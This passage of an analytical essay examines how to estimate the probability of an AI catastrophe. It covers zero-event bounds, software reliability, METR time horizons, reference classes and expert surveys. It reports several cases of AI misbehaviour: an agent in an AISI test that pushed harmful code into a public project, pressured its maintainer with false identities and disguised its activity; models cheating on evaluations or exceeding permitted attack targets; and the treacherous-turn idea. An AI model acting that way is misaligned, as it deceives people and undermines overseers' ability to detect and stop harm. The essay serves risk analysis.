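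The Existential Risk Observatory made a broader objection in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, arguing that those who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the Dutch population, and the country surrendered. An AI system that gained control in this way would then have unlimited time to cause extinction if it had a reason to.

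Losing control does require far fewer deaths than extinction, as the objection says. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and an AI system would also need some means of coercion. It would not have to reach every survivor, which was one of RAND's obstacles, but it would still have to control physical systems or people who would act for it. The Observatory also objected that a superintelligence might use methods that RAND had not considered. A commenter replied that even a superhuman system would have a limited set of tools, and the Observatory accepted that calculations could do little to prove or disprove its scenario.

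Vermeer opposed halting AI development because he thought a halt made sense only if people did not care much about the benefits. This claim is too strong, because someone who wants the benefits could still accept a delay that made them safer to obtain.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

RAND and its critics considered a catastrophe that an AI system causes directly. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the usual form of this view the decisive hypothesis, in which very advanced AI causes a sudden event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. She contrasts it with an accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

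Her main illustration is an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. A government that nobody believes, for example, would struggle to organise a response to a long blackout.

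In Kasirzadeh's account, a small disturbance in one system, such as a software error, spreads to other systems that depend on it. Their failures then overload more systems or feed back and enlarge the original disturbance. Beyond some threshold, even a minor shock can change the whole system abruptly.

Older systemic risks work in much the same way. The failure of one power station can bring down a grid, and a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market. Kasirzadeh also compares the accumulation of AI risks to greenhouse gas emissions and the build-up of nuclear weapons. Noy and Uher describe how just-in-time production, small inventories and long supply chains have made the economy more vulnerable to solar storms, although no company intended this. An accumulative AI catastrophe likewise does not require a system that has its own goals or can outwit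 its opponents, so it lacks the property that most clearly separates loss of control from other hazards.

Risks of a familiar kind can still be hard to measure. Records of blackouts and financial crises show how failures spread, but not where the threshold for permanent collapse lies, and Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate it. Even plentiful data may not be enough, as the financial crisis of 2008 showed. Queen Elizabeth asked economists why nobody had seen it coming. In a letter that Noy and Uher quote at the start of their paper, members of the British Academy replied that many bright people had failed to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

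A slow decline also gives people time to respond. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, so her hypothesis requires damage to outpace repairs for long enough to make society fragile. She gives reasons this could happen, such as feedback between surveillance and public resistance, but doesn't estimate how fast the damage or the repairs would occur.

The distinction affects which outcomes a probability estimate includes. Ord defined an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and excluded combinations of events that are bad only in sum. Under that definition, a long decline would count only if it reached a point where recovery became impossible. A forecaster who thinks only of an AI takeover could leave out such a decline.

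### Which differences make past data less useful

A catastrophe that prevents recovery is worse, but that does not make its probability harder to estimate. An asteroid could also end human history, and astronomers can still calculate the chance of an impact. The benefits of AI mainly affect how quickly people will adopt it and how much risk they will accept. If AI speeds up its own development, a catastrophe could come sooner and leave less time to respond. Data about earlier systems would also go out of date more quickly.

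Even without such feedback, growth in capability breaks the assumption of stationarity, since a record of weak systems may not apply to stronger ones. The risk also depends on human choices, which raises a similar problem because next year's governments and companies may decide differently. Neither problem makes AI unique, since both also apply to nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens. Researchers can still learn something about those hazards from near misses and accidents.

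An AI system that can plan could search for gaps in several defences and defeat them all, even if each had worked against simpler threats. Unlike a volcano, it could also make its own record misleading. This problem is not entirely new, since governments have hidden weapons programmes from inspectors, but a system capable of Bostrom's treacherous turn would look safest just before it became dangerous. Researchers who count AI failures therefore need to know whether the systems could have hidden any.

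## What AI's own short record can bound

A record of past events can bound a future risk if it meets four conditions. The same process must produce the past and future events. The rate of events must hold steady or fall. The record must cover enough exposure, in years or some other unit, that a high rate would have produced events. People must also have noticed the events. The record of eruptions over the past 200,000 years comes close to meeting all four conditions, apart from the gaps that Rougier and colleagues had to correct for.

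AI falls short on each. Chatbots, agents and whatever follows them may not count as one process. Developers keep making their systems more capable and selling them to more people, so nobody can assume a steady rate. Chatbots have been widely used for only four years. People would certainly notice a sudden disaster, but the kind of slow decline Kasirzadeh described could be under way without anyone having counted it as an event.

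### Four years without a catastrophe

After t years without an event, the survival formula still gives an upper bound of about 3/t per year at 95% confidence, compared with 2.3/t at the 10% threshold. As with human fossils, the bound depends on when the record starts.

| Record without an existential catastrophe | Years | 95% upper bound on the yearly rate | Same bound as a probability for one year |
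|---|---|---|---|
| Natural hazards, since the first modern humans | 200,000 | 0.000015 | 0.0015% |
| AI, since it became a research field in 1956 | 70 | 0.043 | 4.2% |
| AI, since chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022 | 4 | 0.75 | 53% |
| A type of AI system that is one year old | 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

AI's full 70-year record gives a tighter bound on risk than a shorter one would, but for most of that time no AI system could have harmed more than a few people. Restricting the record to systems that could harm many people makes it more relevant but leaves almost no data.

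The 53% bound reflects the limits of the data and is not an estimate of the danger. The same bound would apply to a bicycle model that went on sale at the end of 2022, yet we know that bicycles will not end civilisation for reasons unrelated to their sales history.

Four years without a catastrophe also do little to settle smaller disagreements about AI risk. Suppose someone thinks the annual risk of an AI catastrophe is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The chance of four years without a catastrophe is 66% if the annual risk is 10%, and 99.6% if it is 0.1%. After seeing those four years, this person should move from 50:50 to about 60:40 in favour of the lower risk.

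The bound also assumes a steady hazard. If the hazard doubles every year, starting from a rate of λ, the four years add up to λ + 2λ + 4λ + 8λ = 15λ. The record limits that sum to 3.0, so λ could be as high as 0.2 and the rate in the fifth year, 16λ, as high as 3.2, which is a probability of about 96%. If the hazard instead halves every year, the same record limits the fifth-year probability to just under 10%. We cannot use the record to choose between these assumptions, because both are consistent with four years without a catastrophe.

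### What engineers concluded about failure-free software

Software engineers faced the problem of judging safety from a short record long before chatbots existed. Aviation rules require an airliner's critical systems to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, and engineers have to show that a new flight-control program meets this requirement. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much confidence a period of operation without failure can justify.

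If a program fails at a constant rate and an observer starts out knowing nothing about that rate, then after a time t₀ without failure the observer should put the chance of surviving a further time t at t₀/(t₀ + t). The observer should therefore give the program an even chance of lasting as long again. An observer who wants even odds of a billion more hours must first watch the program run for a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

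With four years of data, this formula gives AI a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in the fifth year and a 96% chance within a century. These figures are probabilities, while those in the table are bounds, but they are no more informative about AI. They come from assuming complete ignorance, and the formula would have given the same figures for the bicycle after its first four years. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software. In one of their examples, an engineer who needs a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only a thousand, has to more or less believe in the million hours before testing starts.

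Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a first failure, but not by enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Ten thousand copies tested together would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

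AI systems run in enormous numbers of copies, so they accumulate hours of use quickly, but the bound on future risk depends on the amount of future use compared with past use. Suppose that a million copies work around the clock for a year without causing a catastrophe. That is nearly 9 billion hours, and the 95% bound on the failure rate is about 3.4 per 10 billion hours, stricter than the airliner requirement. But if another million copies run for another year, the expected number of catastrophes at that rate is 3.0, and the bound on the probability of a catastrophe that year is 95%. If use doubles every year, the total hazard doubles too, even when each copy is as safe as before, and the fifth-year bound is the 96% worked out above.

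Littlewood and Strigini warned that an engineer who fixes one fault may introduce a worse one, and they saw no way to rule this out except to run the repaired program for a long time. They also pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two programs are, so a good record for one is weak evidence about the next. These warnings apply more strongly to AI, because developers change far more than a single fault between one model and its successor. Butler and Finelli noted that a failure rate that changes over time needs even more testing than a constant one.

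Rare faults can also stay hidden for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of running.

### How fast the systems have changed

The best-known measurements of how AI is changing come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon completes tasks that take a person two hours about half the time, usually much faster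 than the person would. The horizon does not measure how long the agent can work alone.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |

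The first three rows come from METR's January figures (METR, 2026). The last two come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and include METR's March correction, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier ones by less. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years. In the January figures, it doubled every 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but every 89 days since the start of 2024.

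The individual time-horizon estimates are rough. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated how long the others would take. One of METR's researchers wrote in a post about the method's limits that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He also noted that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen than for software tasks. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

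Cheating makes the newest systems even harder to measure. In June, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if it counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

Most of these problems affect the trend less than they affect the single values. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the trend with the uncertainty in the human times included. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The recalculation did not test for one possible bias, that METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people.

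However, the same proportional increase in time horizon does not always reflect the same improvement in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Much of the growth from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to half an hour therefore required less improvement than the tenfold growth that followed.

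A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are unusually tidy, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that the horizon for real research work is much shorter and has grown much more slowly. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in its update of November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One task was to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the AI designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

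The dispute about the exact growth rate matters less for the zero-event calculation than for forecasts of when AI will automate research. The calculation assumes a steady hazard, which requires the systems of 2026 to be about as dangerous as those of 2023. Naam's estimate is lower but still shows growth, and an error of a factor of two or three would not eliminate a 200-fold change.

AI development may also be speeding up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. This is a mild form of the feedback that I. J. Good predicted in 1965, with people still in charge. Even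 the recent growth rate may therefore be a poor guide to next year's.

None of these measurements is a hazard rate. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not its output. A system that can do twelve-hour tasks could do more damage than one limited to four-minute tasks, but how much more likely a catastrophe becomes also depends on what the system tries to do, who uses it and what obstacles it faces. Safeguards could improve faster than abilities, and the hazard would then fall. METR's series gives reason to doubt that the hazard rate is constant, but it doesn't provide a growing rate to use instead.

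### What incident reports count

AI's record includes many smaller harms. The AI Incident Database and an OECD monitor collect reports of them, largely from the news. Entries include self-driving car crashes, voice-cloning frauds and wrongful arrests after face-recognition errors.

Such collections are useful for learning what kinds of harm occur, but they cannot provide a rate, because nobody knows how many times people used AI without incident. If the number of reports doubles in a year, AI may have become more dangerous, more people may have used it, or more journalists may have been looking for incidents. The collections also miss harms that nobody traced to an AI system and failures that companies did not disclose.

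Researchers could extend a severity curve from these incidents to a catastrophe, as Marani and colleagues did with epidemics, only if small and large events come from the same process. An epidemic that kills a thousand people and one that kills a million both spread from person to person. A car crash can kill only the people near the cars, so a curve fitted to crashes ends at a few dozen deaths however many crashes it includes. Wrongful arrests, however numerous, do not add up to a loss of control. Cyberattacks are a better candidate, since one piece of malicious code can disable a single computer or many thousands, but attackers and defenders both change their methods from year to year.

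An accident that killed everyone would also be far larger than anything in the data. Suppose the worst AI accident on record had killed 100 people. Killing everyone would take 80 million times as many deaths, or nearly eight tenfold steps. If each step makes an event five times rarer, as for epidemics, an accident that killed everyone would be about 330,000 times rarer than the worst one so far. If each step makes it ten times rarer, such an accident would be 80 million times rarer. Both rates of decline could fit a few hundred small incidents reasonably well, but the resulting probabilities differ by a factor of about 240.

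### How regulators learn from near misses

Nuclear regulators also have few disasters to count, so they study events that fell short of one. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has run a programme to do this since 1979. When something goes wrong at a reactor, its analysts calculate the probability that the event would have damaged the core, given what had already failed. They call an event a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

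In a simplified example of the method, a storm cuts a plant's outside power, and the plant has two backup generators that each fail to start one time in 50. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all power is 1 in 2,500. If one generator is under repair that day, the chance is 1 in 50, so the event is a much nearer miss, even though the operators see a generator start in both cases. Analysts can add up these probabilities for all the events in a year and divide by the number of reactors to get a rough yearly rate of core damage per reactor, even if no core was damaged in that period.

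The calculation works because engineers know which barriers a reactor has and have watched pumps, valves and generators succeed or fail many thousands of times. It still goes wrong if barriers fail together. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same job, in the hope that one would work when another failed. The programs often failed on the same inputs, because some inputs were hard for every team, so reliability improved far less than it would have if the failures had been independent.

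AI had near misses of its own in 2026. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents in tests or internal research had taken unauthorised actions against real organisations or people. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how an agent assigned to solve a security exercise tried to get harmful code into a public software project, and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

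Treating this as a precursor means asking what else would have had to fail before it became a catastrophe. Someone would have had to approve the code. The agent would also have had to keep operating after its operators noticed, and then gain enough resources to resist a coordinated response. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The agent would probably also have needed a reason to continue, since AISI concluded that it was trying to complete the exercise it had been given.

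Nobody has a failure rate for any of these steps. If a method has succeeded in all n of its attempts, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2), starting from complete ignorance. The maintainer refused in one attempt out of one, so the formula gives a two in three chance of another refusal, which is hardly more than a guess. AISI wrote that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance, not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

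The steps are not independent either. When someone challenged the agent's code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. Unlike a faulty generator, such an agent can adapt to the defences against it. Multiplying the failure rates of several defences would therefore probably underestimate the probability of disaster.

The incident also shows how patchy the record is. AISI, an institute that specialises in testing AI, found it because its general security monitoring picked up unusual network traffic. Nobody was watching the agents for this behaviour. AISI did not know whether its own record was complete, and it then began to audit its past evaluations for similar actions it might have missed.

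### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's case has a denominator, which incident databases lack. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and found unauthorised actions in 10 runs, or 8%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 4% to 15%.

That is a reasonable estimate of how often agents misbehaved in this exercise, but it doesn't match the rate for any one model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 separate actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%), and the other five models in none of their 44 combined. Zero in 44 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%, so the other models may have been no safer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

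The interval is too narrow because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. That agent left accounts and instructions in public, and agents in other runs found and used them.

The conditions were unusual as well. AISI had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. An error in some of the instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI says the models are not commercially available in this form and that it cannot yet say how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. It is also unsure how far the agent understood that its actions were real. Applying the 8% to ordinary use would require new experiments that change these conditions one at a time to measure how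 much each contributed.

The same data give an even weaker limit on harm. None of the 122 runs led to known harm in the outside world, so the 95% upper bound is 2.4% per run. This would still allow about 24 harmful runs in a thousand similar ones. The bound for a catastrophe is also 2.4%, because the calculation ignores how severe an event is.

A rate measured in one exercise may not carry over to another, even for the same model. After its own agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond the target it is allowed to attack. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, compared with 3% of runs in AISI's exercise. The two tests count different things, but treating either figure as the model's general rate of misbehaviour would have given a badly wrong estimate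 of the other.

Its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 0% on OpenAI's test. This is some evidence that developers can quickly reduce a specific kind of failure once they know about it, although the test covers only the kind that had already happened. The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of trials. Zero failures in 50 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of almost 6%, and zero in 3,000 with a rate of 0.1%. At 0.1%, an agent that people run a million times a day would fail a thousand times a day.

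## Borrowing probabilities from other events in history

When a record is too short to estimate a probability from, forecasters often borrow one from a *reference class*, a set of similar past cases. For example, an insurer has no accident record for someone who got a driving licence yesterday, so it uses the records of other new drivers. Forecasters use the fraction of cases in the class that ended in disaster as a starting probability, or *prior*, then raise or lower it based on evidence about the particular case.

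Every new case belongs to many classes. A new driver may also be a nurse, a city resident and the owner of a red car, and each of these classes has its own accident rate. An insurer can find out which class predicts accidents best, because thousands of new drivers crash every year. Nobody can do this for superhuman AI, so the choice of class depends on judgement about which similarities matter.

### Five reference classes for extinction

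Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, knew of no earlier attempt to apply this method to superhuman AI. His paper won a second prize in an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. He collected dozens of historical frequencies, grouped them into classes and averaged them, giving more weight to those he found more relevant. For extinction within 50 years, he got these results:

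| Reference class | Main cases | Average chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable newcomer | Large animals after humans arrived; island birds after people introduced mammals | 6.7% |
| Inventions that could have seemed threatening | Historic inventions, none of which caused human extinction | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | Cars, medicines and meat | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Reported deaths, extrapolated to 8 billion | 0.07% |
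| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, exploding stars, biological attacks | 0.005% |

The highest result is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to displaced species, followed by known extinction threats, and the results from these two classes are the furthest apart.

He considered the other classes much less informative. Some 58.5% of car models are recalled within 50 years of production, but a recall is very different from an extinction. He also fitted several curves to the few recorded deaths involving AI systems so far, but none passed a statistical test of fit.

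He also estimated the share of the resources now available to people that superhuman AI would control, and got averages of roughly 16% to 26%. His cases included the half of the world's land that humans use and the share of national income that governments spend. These figures are mostly shares of resources, not probabilities of disaster, and AI could control a large share while making people better off. He suggested that existential risk, which includes permanent disempowerment, lies between his figures for extinction and for control. That is plausible, but the two figures measure different things, so we can't tell from the range how likely disempowerment is.

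### Species displaced by more capable ones

People who worry about AI often compare humanity's future with the present situation of gorillas, whose survival depends more on human decisions than on their own. Freitas-Groff turned this comparison into a frequency: about half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans reached their part of the world.

However, humans are only one of eight living species of great ape, and he knew of no extinctions that the other seven had caused. The same extinctions give an average of 6.25% instead of 50% if the class is the arrival of a great ape, and 0.11% if it is the arrival of any of about 450 primate species. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom he quotes, made a similar point about intelligence, which is that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate.

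Another choice is how to measure time. Humans took thousands of years to eliminate these animals, so an AI system that worked at the same speed would cause almost no extinctions in its first 50 years. Freitas-Groff also considered measuring time by the amount of computation that brains or computers perform. On that measure, 50 years of superhuman AI could equal all of human prehistory.

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, studied the same extinctions in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023). He followed a review which concluded that humans had caused most of them in some regions and that climate change had also contributed. According to *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of his analysis, 5% of mammal species weighing at least 10 kilograms disappeared in southern Africa and Arabia, compared with 67% in Australia and its neighbouring islands. African mammals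 had evolved alongside humans and developed defences, whereas Australian mammals suddenly faced skilled hunters.

Forecasters who think AI will spread slowly enough for people to adapt will find the African figure more relevant, while those who expect a sudden jump in ability will prefer the Australian one. Choosing a reference class therefore requires taking a side in the dispute between Narayanan and Kapoor and their critics about how much warning people will get, so the reference class can't settle that dispute.

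Extinction rates also differed by body size. Among mammals of 50 to 150 kilograms, a range that includes most human adults, 36% of species died out, compared with 79% of those above 1,000 kilograms. Nobody would use the 36% to estimate AI risk, because body weight has no plausible connection with the danger. To know which similarities to ignore, a forecaster needs some theory of what causes the harm.

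The extinctions are more useful as evidence about causes. Steinhardt explains that predators rarely eliminate their prey, because they starve when prey becomes scarce. Humans could hunt one species to extinction because they had other food. By the same reasoning, AI's dependence on people to run its power stations would protect some people only until machines could do the work. Researchers can watch for that condition, but they can't tell from this argument how likely it is.

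### Technologies that did not end the world

Sceptics often prefer a reference class of past technologies that people feared. Before the first atomic test, for example, physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a forum post, reports the critics' point that the base rate of human extinction is zero. The base rate of cities destroyed by a single bomb was also zero before August 1945, and the post calls the critics' point only mild comfort.

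Forecasters can assign a probability above zero to an event that has never happened. Freitas-Groff used a standard rule that adds half a disaster and half a success to the observed record. After n inventions without an extinction, the chance that the next one causes extinction is 0.5/(n + 1). He went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction.

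His results imply that he counted about nine broad categories or 81 separate inventions old enough for the 50-year calculation. Nine categories give a 5% chance of extinction and 81 inventions give 0.6%, although both counts describe the same history. The estimate also depends on the starting assumption. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for software, which initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, would give 9% for the nine categories.

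He also calculated an upper bound, using the same reasoning as the survival bound but with inventions in place of years. If each invention has the same probability p of causing extinction, the chance that n of them cause none is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 1% gives p = 1 − 0.01^(1/n), which is 40% for nine categories and 5.5% for 81 inventions.

The bound applies to AI only if AI is no more dangerous than a typical invention on the list, which is what people disagree about. The list may also count some inventions as safe too early. Nuclear weapons have not caused extinction in 81 years, but they still exist, so the outcome is not yet known.

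People who see AI as a normal technology would instead compare it with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change how most industries work. None has caused extinction, but there have been few of them. With ten examples, Freitas-Groff's rule would still give a 4.5% chance of extinction from the next one, only because the list is so short.

The historical record is more informative about whether a technology will transform society, because some technologies have already done so. One estimate is an 18% chance for an invention that seemed capable of it beforehand, and 1.3% for any invention on the same list. Even here, the choice of which inventions to count changes the answer by a factor of 14. A transformation can also be good, as the spread of electricity mostly was.

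### Catastrophes that killed at least 1% of humanity

Steinhardt started from large disasters of any kind rather than things that resemble AI. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world population at the time. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 killed at least 1% in less than a decade: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, according to the list in his draft.

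Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2% per year. He found that the frequency of events above the 1% threshold was roughly proportional to 1/r, where r is the share of humanity killed. An event that kills 10% should therefore be a tenth as common as one that kills 1%, with a rate of 0.2% per year, or about 5% over 25 years.

This figure rests on very few events. Only two of the 17 killed more than 10% of humanity, the Plague of Justinian and the Black Death, and both happened before 1500. Steinhardt put the Black Death's toll at 27% of the world's population, about twice the top of the range that other researchers give. His 5% estimate still holds up fairly well, because it lies between a simple count and an upper bound. Two such events in the roughly 2,250 years his list spans give about 2% per 25 years, and the absence of any since 1500 gives an upper bound of about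 10% at the 10% threshold.

He could not establish that the rate was steady. Two statistical tests showed no clear change between 1500 and 1900, but the number of recorded catastrophes rose between 1850 and 1950, perhaps because people kept better records. It then fell sharply. His data contain nine famines in the first half of the twentieth century and one in the second, a drop he attributed to better food production and storage. He also considered measuring exposure by economic growth instead of years. The world economy has doubled as many times since 1900 as in the previous 1,900 years, so on that measure there should have been far more recent catastrophes than the data show.

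The 1/r rule also fails if extended to extinction. It implies that an event capable of killing everyone occurs about once every 5,000 years. At that rate, humanity would have had about 4 chances in a billion billion of surviving for 200,000 years. Steinhardt used the rule only for smaller catastrophes, where he had data.

His 5% is a *baseline*, the risk that exists without AI. To estimate the *uplift*, or how much AI adds, he looked for causes that past catastrophes and extinctions shared. Most involved large natural events, self-replicating organisms new to their victims, or organised groups of people seeking land or power. AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, and developers might train them to cooperate in much larger groups than people can. On the other hand, no earlier technology had caused a catastrophe by his definition, and AI might help prevent famines.

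He concluded that AI adds another 10 percentage points over 25 years, for a total of 15%. He did not derive this increase from his count, and he left its justification to a later post. The historical data therefore support only a third of the total, and the rest is his judgement about AI. Both parts estimate the risk of events that kill a tenth of humanity, not the risk of extinction.

### How the weights decide the answer

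A forecaster who cannot choose one reference class can average several. For example, they could use only Freitas-Groff's two favourite classes, displaced species (6.7%) and known extinction threats (0.005%).

| Weight on displaced species | Weight on known threats | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 6.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 99% | 0.07% |

The known threats contribute almost nothing to any of these averages, so each result is nearly equal to 6.7% multiplied by the weight given to displaced species. Instead of choosing between classes, the forecaster now has to choose that weight, which no historical count can supply.

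The type of average also matters. With equal weights, the ordinary average is 3.4%, while the geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude, is about 0.2%. Across all his classes, Freitas-Groff got 3.8% with the ordinary average and 0.03% with the geometric mean, which is more than 100 times lower. The ordinary average makes sense if exactly one class is right and the weights are each class's chance of being that one, while the geometric mean makes more sense if every class is a rough measurement of the same quantity. Neither case fits these classes well, because all of them may be wrong and none was a measurement of AI.

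### Whether a reference class can persuade a sceptic

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class. For a coin toss, they say, past experience is a highly reliable guide. An insurer's estimate of accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data it uses, which is good enough for its business. A possible Greek exit from the eurozone was harder to classify, because forecasters could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. They consider extinction from AI far harder to classify than that. In their view, animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution provide no information about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

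Narayanan and Kapoor object on grounds of political justification as well as accuracy. A government that restricts the release of AI models because of a probability has to explain that probability to the people the restriction burdens. Someone who rejects the comparison with extinct mammals has no reason to accept a number based on it. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as academic work, and they agree that past catastrophes can offer qualitative insights.

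Steinhardt defended base rates by comparing them with stories, which people find persuasive even when they are too specific to be likely. If a story about AI has five steps and each has a 70% chance of following from the last, the whole story has only a 17% chance of coming true. Starting from a count of real events protects forecasters against overestimating the probability of such stories. But many stories can end in catastrophe, so the low probability of any one does not show that the total risk is low.

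Freitas-Groff considered the complaint that the method leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing the class that suits it. He replied that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 50%, for instance, has to explain why AI resembles humans arriving in Australia more than it resembles most of the other cases. He also cited psychological research finding that people usually forecast better when they start from base rates. That research covers questions with known answers and many comparable cases, so it is weaker support for using the method on AI.

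Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the method cannot produce a number that a reasonable sceptic must accept. But the lack of a good reference class undermines low estimates as much as high ones, so their objection does not show that the risk is small. A reader commenting on their essay made a similar point, asking how they could be confident that restrictions on AI were unnecessary if the risk was so uncertain. Defenders of base rates have shown that the method makes people state their comparisons openly, which is useful even when nobody agrees on the result.

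Reference classes supply only a prior for AI risk. Steinhardt's 5% is a reasonable estimate for large catastrophes of familiar kinds, and Freitas-Groff's 99% figures would be bounds if AI were a typical invention, but AI is neither a familiar kind of catastrophe nor a typical invention.

A prior this uncertain also limits how close later evidence can bring people's estimates. Suppose researchers find a warning sign that is ten times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction as if it will not. Someone who started from 4%, the rounded ordinary average of the classes, should raise their estimate to about 29%. Someone who started from the geometric average of 0.03% should raise it only to 0.3%. Their estimates would still differ by a factor of almost 100, even though both people used the same history and saw the same warning sign.

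## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

Reference classes give starting probabilities that differ by a factor of 100, so most published figures for AI risk come from asking people for their judgement. An *expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for collecting and combining these judgements. Many of the percentages in newspapers come from looser exercises, and the result can depend heavily on how the organisers word the question, whom they ask and how they combine the answers.

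### How a judgement becomes a number

The informal 2008 Oxford poll that Noy and Uher cited also asked about disasters before 2100 that would fall short of extinction. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median, or middle, answer to each question.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
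| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

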